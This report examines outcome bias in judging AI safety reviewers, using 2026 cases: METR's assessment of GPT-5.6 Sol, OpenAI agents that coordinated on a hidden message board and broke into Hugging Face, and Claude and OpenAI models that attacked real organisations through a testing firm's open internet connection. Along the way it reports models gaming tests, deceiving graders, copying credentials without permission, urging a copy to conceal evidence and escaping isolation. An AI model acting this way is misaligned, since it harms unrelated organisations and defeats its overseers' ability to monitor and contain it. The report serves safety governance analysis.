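# Outcome bias in judging AI safety reviewers after failures they could not foresee

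## What AI safety reviewers sign, and two ways of misjudging them

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as worse because it turned out badly, even when the rater knows everything the decider knew. Psychologists have studied it mostly through medical decisions and gambles, but it also affects how people judge AI safety reviewers. Before a company releases a powerful AI model, these reviewers test the model or its safeguards and write down how dangerous they think the model is. If harm follows, critics reread the report with that harm in mind, and it looks worse than it did when it was finished.

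In this report, a reviewer is any person or body, inside or outside the developer, that tests an AI system or its safeguards and reports on the risk. A red-teamer is a reviewer who looks for failures by trying to provoke them, for instance by disguising a forbidden request until the model answers it. A sign-off is a reviewer's statement that, within a stated scope, the risk found is acceptable or no disqualifying problem turned up. It doesn't need a signature and is often a paragraph in a longer document.

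### Who reviews, and what they get to see

The first reviewers are the developer's own staff. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its policy for risks on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under it, staff run automated tests on every covered model and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. If a model crosses a danger threshold, they also compile a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, the evidence that those protections work, and the remaining risk. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, internal experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues then look for flaws in it.

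Companies also bring in outside assessors. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three arrangements. Some assessors run their own tests on an early version of a model. Others check the company's methods, as with the gpt-oss models, because few organisations beyond the big developers could have rerun the experiments. Subject experts probe a model directly. For GPT-5, a panel tried its own biological scenarios on a version that refuses nothing, then scored how much it would help a novice. OpenAI distinguishes this probing from red-teaming, which attacks particular safeguards. It offers to pay all its outside assessors and never makes payment depend on the result.

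Red-teaming can also be fairly junior work. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in or close to red-teaming in China, including company employees, outsourced testers and staff of independent testing firms. More than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience.

Reviewers also include nonprofits such as METR, which measures what AI models can do, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) credit the two government bodies with finding problems before release that developers then fixed. They also report that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only "black-box" access, meaning they could send the model text and read its replies but not see its internals.

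A few reviewers get more access. For its June 2026 assessment of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a "railfree" version of the model and its raw chain of thought, the text a model produces while working toward an answer. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR told readers not to take the result for "robust formal oversight". The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published require assessors to get written approval before publishing, and they treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. So the public may well see a reviewer's conclusion without the evidence behind it.

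### Who decides

Someone other than the reviewer usually decides whether to release, continue or stop. At OpenAI, the reports go to a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders, which makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, accepts the remaining risk and makes the go/no-go decision, and may do so without the group's participation. The board can reverse the decision.

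At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The policy also provides for outside reviewers, who must comment on whether the Risk Report contains enough information, how good its reasoning is and where they disagree with it. But they receive the report at about the same time as the board and have 30 days to respond, so their comments can arrive after the executives have decided. Anthropic says it will try to make the outside review earlier.

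The published statements differ in what they claim as well as in who makes them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, states that the company had put safeguards in place "to sufficiently minimize the associated risks". METR said it did not believe that one model in that family could fully automate AI research. If a safeguard against misuse later failed, that would cast doubt on OpenAI's statement but not on METR's. A headline saying that the model "passed safety review" would obscure this difference.

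Inside a company, the line between reviewing and deciding can blur. Brundage and colleagues describe a conflict of interest in which safety teams face pressure to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. A reviewer who gives in shares responsibility for the result with whoever applied the pressure.

### What a clean test result can show

One successful attack shows that a flaw exists, but testing cannot show that there are none, because even after a thousand failed attacks, an untried one might succeed.

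If testers make n independent attempts to break a model and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. Ten thousand failed attacks therefore leave room for a rate of 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model that receives ten million requests of the same kind could fail 3,000 times even though the test was sound. This bound also assumes that later users make the same kinds of requests as the testers, but a determined attacker will look for requests the testers didn't try.

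CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concluded after a workshop with people from universities, government and industry that red-teaming gives a "snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions", which people often read as a guarantee. CSET says the snapshot is narrow partly because the developer predicts which harms matter and picks testers and scenarios to match, so the exercise misses harms the developer overlooked. It adds that testers mostly examine a model by itself, although some failures appear only once the model is connected to other software. Ren and colleagues heard a related complaint in their interviews, that subtler risks to vulnerable users tended to go unnoticed until after release.

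Capability tests have a similar weakness. A score reflects what the testers managed to get out of the model, and someone with better tools or more patience may get more. OpenAI therefore treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* also says this, and commits the company to recording why it finds a risk acceptable and what reasonably foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. Such a record would be very useful to anyone judging the decision later.

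According to Brundage and colleagues, companies also frequently update their models after a test without letting outsiders re-examine them, and an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. The judgement calls are also getting harder. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a danger threshold for automated AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective assessment than it would like.

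Financial auditors have long faced this problem. Brundage and colleagues point to the profession's "expectations gap", in which the public thinks an audit guarantees the absence of fraud while auditors see their job as more modest. An AI reviewer who wrote "we found no serious problem in two weeks of black-box testing" can likewise expect to be judged after an incident as if they had guaranteed safety, though the statement remains true. A reviewer who wrote "this model is safe" claimed more than any test could support, whether or not an incident followed.

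### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) uses a case that distinguishes outcome bias from the better-known hindsight bias. A 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of pain from a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decides to operate, and the man dies.

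Someone shows outcome bias if they accept that the risk was 8% and would have approved of the operation had the man lived, but now call it a bad decision. Hindsight bias is the belief, once the outcome is known, that it was more predictable than it was, as when someone says that the death was always likely and the doctor should have seen it coming. Both biases can affect the same judgment, so Baron and Hershey fixed the probabilities in their experiments to isolate outcome bias.

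A dated note of how likely the reviewer thought a failure was makes hindsight bias harder to sustain. It does much less against outcome bias, since Baron and Hershey's subjects were told the 8% risk of death and still, on average, rated the doctor lower when the patient died. AI reviewers are exposed to both biases. OpenAI describes its threshold decisions as holistic judgements on all the available evidence. That is probably the right way to make them, but it leaves no recorded probability for anyone to check afterwards.

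Much of the argument after an incident is about whether the failure was foreseeable. A failure was foreseeable if a competent reviewer with the same information, access and time would have treated it as a real risk. This test is stricter than asking whether anyone could have imagined the failure, because nearly everyone can imagine it afterward. A reviewer who skipped a check that competent colleagues routinely run cannot call the result unforeseeable just because he did not foresee it himself.

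### When a bad outcome is fair evidence

Outcomes carry information, so it would be a mistake always to ignore them. Baron and Hershey distinguish facts known only to the decider, facts known only to the later judge, and facts known to both. Only the judge knows the outcome, and can legitimately use it when the decider had information the judge lacks, because a bad result hints at what that information was. Someone who knows only that a space-shuttle launch ended in disaster can reasonably start by suspecting a bad decision.

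An invented example shows how much suspicion is reasonable. Suppose 80% of reviewers are careful and 20% careless, and that incidents follow 2% of careful sign-offs and 6% of careless ones. Out of 1,000 sign-offs, the careful reviewers write 800 and see 16 incidents. The careless ones write 200 and see 12. So if all anyone knows is that an incident happened, the chance that the reviewer was careless is

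(0.20 × 0.06) / (0.20 × 0.06 + 0.80 × 0.02) = 12/28, or about 43%.

One incident has roughly doubled the suspicion, from 20% to 43%. That is a good reason to open the file and a poor reason to convict, since a careful reviewer is still the likelier explanation. (The absence of an incident, for what it's worth, lowers the figure only from 20% to a little over 19%. A single release that went well says almost nothing in the reviewer's favour.)

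If the file shows that the work was careful, the reviewer is one of the 800, and the incident is one of the 16 expected even with careful work. The incident is then no further evidence about the quality of the review, so counting it against the reviewer is outcome bias.

Real files are less conclusive. If 90% of careful reviewers leave a file that looks careful, and 10% of careless ones do too, then such a file alone lowers the chance that the reviewer was careless to about 3%, and the incident raises it to about 8%. Some suspicion is fair as long as the file's reliability is in doubt.

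The kind of incident matters even more. A failure that routine checks nearly always catch might follow 1% of careful sign-offs and 20% of careless ones. One such incident would then raise the chance that the sign-off was careless from 20% to 83%. A failure that no available test would have caught follows careful and careless sign-offs equally often, so the chance stays at 20%. The change depends on how much difference careful work would have made, and the size of the harm doesn't affect it.

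Reviewers whose contracts keep the file confidential cannot use it in public to defend themselves against the 43%. Outsiders who then judge them by the outcome may be reasoning properly from the little information they have, and Baron and Hershey allow that outcomes deserve more weight when deciders have a motive to mislead the people evaluating them. The solution is to let someone trustworthy read the file.

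An outcome can also inform the next decision. Baron and Hershey give the example of a bet on a deck of cards whose mix of red and black nobody knows. Drawing a card gives information about the mix, but it can't make the earlier bet wiser or more foolish. Similarly, a test plan that was reasonable in June may be careless in August if an incident in July exposed what it leaves out, but the June review should still be judged by what people knew at the time.

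There is still a respectable case for judging by results. Baron and Hershey concede that heavier punishment for worse consequences can make sense as a general rule, because it is usually hard to establish what somebody knew. Researchers have also disputed how far such judgements count as a bias. Hershey and Baron later criticised other research for failing to establish one, and Lipshitz (1995) replied in *Judgment by Outcomes* that researchers could study the practice without settling the question. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Should We Base Moral Judgments on Intentions or Outcomes?*, judging by outcomes is sometimes the best way to improve performance, but it is poorly suited to cases where good prior knowledge exists or where nobody can risk several rounds of trial and error. Reviews meant to prevent catastrophes fall under the second exception.

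### Five questions to ask of a case

1. What had the reviewer been shown by that date? This covers the version of the model, the depth of access, the time allowed and any warnings already in hand. Later discoveries stay out.

2. What would competent peers have done with the same information, access and time? If most of them would have passed the model too, the fault may lie with the state of the art, or with whoever set the conditions.

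3. What did the sign-off claim? A narrow statement about one capability does not become false because something outside its scope broke. An overconfident one was a fault from the day of publication, even if nothing ever happened.

4. Who decided? The reviewer may have warned, recommended or merely measured, while somebody else with other things to weigh chose to go ahead.

5. What happened to reviewers afterwards? The people who do the next review will have watched how this one ended. They may become more cautious, put less in writing or turn the work down, and whether they did so is a separate matter from whether their colleague deserved the blame.

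## METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol and the Hugging Face break-in, 2026

On 26 June 2026, METR published a short statement about GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three models that OpenAI was preparing to release. METR had found the model hard to measure because it cheated so much, but was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed the misbehaviour. Fifteen days later, AI agents at OpenAI, some of them running on GPT-5.6 Sol, began breaking into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that works through a long task on its own, using software tools.) OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could hack, and the agents went looking for ways to cheat on the test.

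Parts of METR's statement look bad in light of the break-in. But most of the intrusion came from another model, which METR never examined, and OpenAI staff had seen warning signs that METR may not have heard about. METR, the staff who responded to an early alert and OpenAI's leadership each knew different things and made different choices, so they should be judged separately.

### What METR measured

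METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR works this out by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

For this review, OpenAI gave METR the final and railfree versions of the model and a guide to setting up its coding software. It also told METR about some incidents of misbehaviour within the company and updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside four large developers. METR's list of what it received doesn't include access to OpenAI's monitoring systems.

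METR had trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its draft submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated cheating attempts.

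| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

None of the three methods is obviously right. Counting every cheat as a failure can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting cheats as successes credits the model with work it skipped. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval runs up to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR wrote that it didn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

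METR judged from other test scores that OpenAI shared, and from the long-term trend in AI progress, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models at software and research work. It therefore did not believe that the model met OpenAI's Critical threshold, the highest danger level, for AI self-improvement. This independent finding rested partly on the developer's own numbers, as METR told its readers. The blogger thezvi agreed that the evidence ruled out that threshold in *GPT-5.6*, a long commentary from before the break-in.

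### The "reassuring sign"

METR mainly tested what the model could do and spent less effort on its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. It still commented on alignment, noting that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and called this "a reassuring sign about OpenAI's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment".

METR reasoned that because OpenAI had detected and reported this conduct, it would probably also detect something worse, such as a model that systematically sought power or only pretended to be aligned. METR credited three practices. OpenAI monitored internal use extensively, shared its findings with METR, and avoided training against the model's chain of thought. Such training might have taught the model to hide its intentions.

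METR also gave reasons to worry. OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR wrote that if future models misbehaved much less, they might just have learned to avoid detection. Ruling that out would require deep access to a company's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release review does not provide.

Critics questioned METR's reassurance before anything had gone wrong. thezvi wrote that METR "tries to spin this as kind of reassuring", and conceded that the point was valid, but objected that the main news was that the model tried such things even when it was likely to be caught. Transformer remarked on how much of its brief summary METR had spent reassuring people. It also pointed to a finding by Apollo Research, another outside group with early access, that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples,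 compared with 43% for a version of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The model may have been less aware of being tested, or it may have stopped putting the thought into words, in which case this sign of awareness was already becoming less visible.

OpenAI's own tests gave METR's view some support. In the system card, OpenAI reported that an automated monitor reading the model's chain of thought did about as well with GPT-5.6 Sol as with GPT-5.5, averaged over several kinds of misbehaviour. The new model was somewhat better at controlling its chain of thought on instruction, but both models rarely succeeded. At a typical length, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1.3% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%.

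METR's comment probably didn't lull many people into complacency. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* presented the cheating as the key finding, and so did Transformer's headline.

### How OpenAI rated the model's hacking ability

On the day of METR's statement, OpenAI released the model to a small group of partners, a limit the US government had requested, and published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). In the full card, published on 9 July, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cybersecurity but below Critical. By OpenAI's definitions, a High model removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking. A Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a general goal.

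The High rating was easy to justify because the model scored 96.7% on a difficult set of hacking puzzles. To test for Critical, OpenAI had it spend days trying to attack widely used, well-defended software, including web browsers. It found credible weaknesses and got further with one of them than GPT-5.5 had, but it did not produce a complete working attack. OpenAI concluded that the models "were unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets" in its tests. Irregular, an outside testing company, also found limitations against such targets. In the results thezvi quoted, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of the 197 challenges in Irregular's hardest set.

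The card's findings on the model's conduct were less reassuring. OpenAI had used the new model to replay its employees' coding sessions and looked for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. These turned up in about one task in 400, more often than with GPT-5.5. In an example from internal use, the model was supposed to keep a job running and, to do so, searched for hidden login credentials and copied them to another machine without permission. OpenAI called the absolute rates low, but Transformer and thezvi disagreed.

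### From the first signs to the disclosure

OpenAI published a technical report on the break-in on 26 August. The dates below come from OpenAI, except those of the two assessments.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-May | During training, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart begin leaving one another messages on an internal service. |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using this message board and sees agents reaching the internet without permission. |
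| 26 June | METR and OpenAI publish their assessments. The same day, agents in a hacking test gain administrator control of the internal service. |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to the hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 4–6 July | The service fails. Responders discover the takeover, cut off the agents' access and make repairs. |
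| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests. |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet and start a new message board. |
| 9 July | OpenAI publishes the full system card. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate, and it connects its agents to the intrusion. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly. |

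The model mainly responsible for the break-in was an experimental one that OpenAI used only for internal research and never planned to release. It was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work well with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. One agent running on it repeated an attack on a different Hugging Face server, and another copied private data into a public dataset. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on both models so that the tests would show their full abilities.

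Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board during the period they studied and about 700 joined the attack. By pooling their discoveries, the agents reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. Someone who had carefully tested one copy of the model might still not have predicted what many copies could do together.

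### METR

METR's statement covers GPT-5.6 Sol but does not mention the experimental model. The August investigators, two of whom work for METR, couldn't run that model either, because OpenAI had withdrawn it even from its own researchers.

It is not publicly known whether OpenAI had told METR about the signs OpenAI's team saw in late May. METR mentions "incidents that OpenAI shared with us", but nothing about a message board or about agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's August post doesn't say whether METR knew. There are two weak hints that it did not. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July outage did not know how significant the messages were, so whoever briefed METR in June may not have known either. And when Wijk and colleagues mention the May events, they cite a conference talk that OpenAI gave that summer, though a confidentiality agreement would explain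 the citation equally well. If METR did know, its comfort would be much harder to defend.

People with comparable information reached similar conclusions. Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. thezvi thought OpenAI was underplaying the model's misconduct, but he still didn't think the model was "capable of the scary thing" and would have released it without delay. Because he wrote that before the break-in, the outcome could not have influenced him, and his view is better evidence of what a competent observer would have concluded in June than anything written in August.

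A break-in carried out mostly by another model does not contradict METR's narrow claim about automating AI research. OpenAI, not METR, chose what to release, which tests to run and under what safeguards.

The best case against METR is that it took reassurance from monitoring it had not tested. A list of caught incidents doesn't show how many the monitors missed. If OpenAI's monitors had flagged 20 cases, there could have been 20 in total or 200. To find out, someone has to stage misbehaviour and count how much of it the monitors catch. METR knew how to run such a test, since one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the monitors there (METR, 2026).

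OpenAI said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the post that accompanied the technical report, that its chain-of-thought monitors covered many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents. The monitors did not run on the hacking tests that led to the break-in.

METR would reply that it had disclosed the limits of its assessment. It told readers that it had concentrated on capabilities, that the review was not robust formal oversight, and that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. It called the detected misbehaviour a positive sign about "some of" OpenAI's safety practices. The monitoring it praised was of internal deployments, and a hacking test is arguably not an internal deployment.

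This reply is good but incomplete. METR's remark about needing deep access concerned whether later models might learn to evade the monitors. METR never said plainly that it had not checked how well the monitors were working in June. A caveat helps readers judge how far to trust an inference, but it doesn't strengthen the inference. METR would have been safer writing "OpenAI caught some misbehaviour, and we don't know what share" than "reassuring".

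METR's other premise, that someone who looked could see what the models were doing, held up rather well. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the agents as "highly explicit" in their chains of thought about trying to deceive the test's automatic grader. That is evidence about the models, but METR shouldn't get credit for its June reasoning, because excusing a weak inference that turned out half right would also be outcome bias.

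METR overread its evidence in one passage of a heavily qualified statement, which would have been a fault even without the July break-in. The break-in adds very little to the case against METR, because most of the failure lay in a model that METR never saw. GPT-5.6 Sol's smaller role makes the break-in slightly more informative about METR's assessment, but METR had been measuring skill at software and research, not at breaking into companies.

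After the break-in, critics publicly faulted OpenAI, and a search found no criticism of METR over its June review. OpenAI brought METR back, and Wijk and Cotra spent six days at the company with Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, studying what the agents had done. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 by its own estimate.

The August terms were still restrictive. The scope that OpenAI and the investigators agreed on excluded the May training incidents, the effectiveness of the safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could redact anything not already public, but the investigators reported that, apart from cases they noted in the text, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admitted they had been aware that a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after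 future incidents, and that this "impacted judgment calls" in the drafting and editing. Wijk and colleagues say they stand by their substantive claims.

Their candour about this is to their credit, but it shows that the risk of losing access puts pressure on an outside reviewer. METR had suffered no visible blame for the June statement. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quoted a similar complaint about relying on the companies, that "you have to stay on their good side." Platformer observed that no rule had required OpenAI to publish the details of the attack. The Decoder reported that METR has since called for independent investigations of such incidents.

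### The on-call staff

The staff who answered the alert of 27 June already knew a good deal, though less than OpenAI knows now. The alert was about a scan of the company's internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI, they also found that the agents were using an internal service as an improvised message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff then advised that stopping the test was not required.

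The on-call staff can be partly defended. A hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so activity that would be alarming elsewhere can look normal during one. Stopping a run over a false alarm wastes expensive work. Responders did not find the previous day's administrator takeover until 5 July, and OpenAI hasn't said whether anyone had told the on-call staff what another team saw in May.

OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards because it understood the test to be sealed off. The agents broke that isolation when they passed messages between separate tests and pushed into the company's network, even though their task involved hacking. The responders found this out on the day. A competent colleague with the same facts would probably have treated a wider escape as a real risk, and at least paused the run or told someone senior.

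It is harder to say what real colleagues would have done, because few had ever faced such an alert. OpenAI reported that the UK AI Security Institute stopped its tests of OpenAI models and contained the activity within about an hour of noticing odd data transfers on 28 July. But that was a week after the Hugging Face disclosure, when people in the field had reason to be nervous.

The staff's instructions matter too. OpenAI's August plan includes clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. That suggests the old rules were unclear. If so, whoever left an on-call responder to work these things out during an alert is partly at fault.

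The advice may also have mattered less than the timeline suggests. It concerned a test that was running in June, but the break-in came from tests that OpenAI started after shutting the agents out and repairing the service in early July. Stopping the June test would have prevented the break-in only if it had led someone to investigate the messages properly, which might well have happened but is a guess.

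OpenAI published its own assessment on 26 August. It wrote in its technical report that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the accompanying post it wrote that they "should have". The second wording assigns fault rather than only saying that things might have gone differently, so it has to be justified by what people knew in May and June.

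On that basis, "should have" seems right for 27 June, because the responders had already found the message board and the route into the network. The signs in late May are harder to judge, because OpenAI has said little about who saw them, how serious they looked or whether anyone escalated them.

In its post, OpenAI does not name the staff or mention any disciplinary action. It attributes the failure to weaknesses in how the company responded to early warnings and escalated them. This is fairer to someone on call than naming them publicly, but it also keeps outsiders from learning who knew what.

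### OpenAI's leadership

More of the responsibility belongs to the people higher up who decided how OpenAI ran its tests and passed on warnings. Their most important decision was probably to restart testing on 7 July. By then OpenAI's responders had found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service, and OpenAI had told the software's maker about the flaw the agents had used. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing a day later.

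OpenAI says that neither the existence of the message board nor the significance of the messages was "apparent to the leaders responsible for" the July response. That may well be true, but one team had seen the board in late May and responders had identified it on 27 June, and neither time did the information reach the people who needed it. Leaders can't be blamed for ignoring a report they never received, but somebody was still responsible for making sure that such reports reached them.

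The leadership had other reasons for caution, and they didn't need the break-in to see them:

- The system card described a model that got around restrictions more often than its predecessor, and METR had found record levels of cheating.
- The creators of ExploitGym had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group.
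- The main model was one that OpenAI had trained to keep going and to collaborate.
- Agents had already reached the internet without permission in May.

Agents had left test environments before, so running such models on such tasks with reduced safeguards and no chain-of-thought monitoring carried an obvious risk that they would do it again. An attack on another company was less predictable. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the environment, and that the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. The exact form of the failure may therefore have been unforeseeable, but competent leaders should have planned for some kind of escape.

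OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the activity and alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. But the company had used the findings of its investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so they are likely to look better than the one it could have switched on in early July. Even so, OpenAI chose not to run any such monitor, and its leadership could have known that at the time.

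OpenAI's statement that its safeguards would "sufficiently minimize" the risks concerned the models that customers would use, so the break-in undermines it less than it may seem to. In later experiments, OpenAI found that running the models with ChatGPT's production software and instructions could make them more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. The break-in is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI was wrong to release GPT-5.6 Sol with those protections.

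The Critical rating is harder to judge. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that AI safety experts took the break-in as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. That is a reasonable argument about the experimental model, or about hundreds of agents working together. But OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, its published test results remain accurate, and Irregular's findings had been consistent with them. It is fair to ask whether the people who finished the system card knew about the takeover their colleagues had discovered four days earlier, and whether they considered its implications. OpenAI answers neither question in its August post.

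Most of the public blame went to OpenAI as a whole. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions because the investigation was still under way. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, Branch (2026) called on Congress to investigate. OpenAI had started disclosing early, and it accepted in its first announcement that the incident showed a need for better protection and monitoring during tests (OpenAI, 2026). By late August it was writing that the incident "should never have occurred".

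OpenAI also became more cautious, which slowed its own work. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It made chain-of-thought monitoring compulsory for all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule will stop some harmless tests, but the next person on call won't have to defend a personal hunch about whether to stop, whatever the outcome.

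## Safety tests that reached real targets: Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute, 2026

The Hugging Face break-in resulted from a developer's own test. Within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, it emerged that outside reviewers' tests had also let AI models attack unrelated people and organisations. Irregular, the company that had tested GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking ability, had left some of its test machines connected to the internet by mistake, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had connected its machines on purpose. Both had created risks through their own safety tests, so neither could say, as METR could, that somebody else had set up the test.

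### The open connection at Irregular

Irregular builds simulated computer networks in which developers test how well their models can hack. In a typical exercise, called capture-the-flag, the tester invents a company, hides a piece of data on one of its machines and asks the model to break in and find it.

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff started on 23 July and stopped all the company's hacking tests that day, once they saw signs that a model might have reached the internet. They checked 141,006 test runs in which this could have happened. In six of them, a Claude model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations in total.

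In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as the invented target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In the fifth, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed in about an hour. It then got into a security company's infrastructure. In the sixth, an internal research model searched about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one, but stopped when it identified the target as real. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

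Anthropic's instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. This was untrue because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with Irregular.

Other customers had the same problem. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website whose name matched an invented target, and had operated the site with login details it found. Meta also made a related disclosure. Irregular wrote in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that all the later disclosures concerned the issue that one customer had made public on 30 July.

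In September, Anthropic (2026) reported a fourth incident, which happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company's July search had relied on an AI agent and had missed a set of transcripts. With seven harmful runs now known, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside its hacking tests, and found nothing else as severe.

### How the companies described responsibility

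Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a commitment about repairs and falls a little short of accepting all the blame. The same post lists steps that Anthropic and Irregular could each have taken, such as checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the tests. One omission was Anthropic's own, since its prompts did not limit where the model could look for the hidden data. CyberScoop quoted the company's reference to a "blameless postmortem culture", the engineering custom of studying how a failure happened without looking for someone to blame.

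Irregular's explanation focused on the company name. Its engineers normally check that an invented name doesn't belong to anyone, but this time they missed an obscure real domain, which Irregular attributed to "human oversight". Irregular acknowledged that most of the problems it found came from internet access controls. It traced the issue to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic says its three incidents involved three different scenarios.

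An unlucky name explains the Opus 4.7 attacks and the OpenAI case, but not the malicious software or the search through 9,000 targets. The open connection explains all of them, and it makes Irregular look more blameworthy because it is harder to excuse.

OpenAI attributed the incident to a misconfiguration in the testing environment, thanked Irregular for its work and promised to review its own approach to outside testing. It didn't say whether its staff should have checked the connection themselves.

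Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported the misunderstanding with a testing partner. But headlines put the developer first, as in PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Irregular probably suffered less public embarrassment than its customers.

A competent tester who tells a model that it has no internet access would confirm that this is true. Checking a connection is easy compared with building a simulated company. Either side could have done it, but each seems to have assumed that the other was handling it. That was careless from the first run, before any model had attacked anyone.

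The missed name clash is more forgivable. Irregular had checked for one, and a domain name that is free one month may be registered the next. The clash would have done no harm on an isolated network.

Irregular also pointed to its working conditions. Developers typically want results within 48 to 72 hours, a pre-release assessment involves thousands of simulations, and ordinary security software flags nearly everything in the logs of a hacking test. Irregular said the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. These are good reasons for missing a stray attack in the logs, but they have little bearing on the connection, which somebody could have tested before the first simulation.

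### The harmless runs

Six of the 141,006 runs were harmful, or one in 23,501. Nobody has published how many of the harmless runs had the same fault. The number could be anywhere from a handful to 141,000, because Anthropic describes the whole set as runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access but doesn't say how many actually had an open connection.

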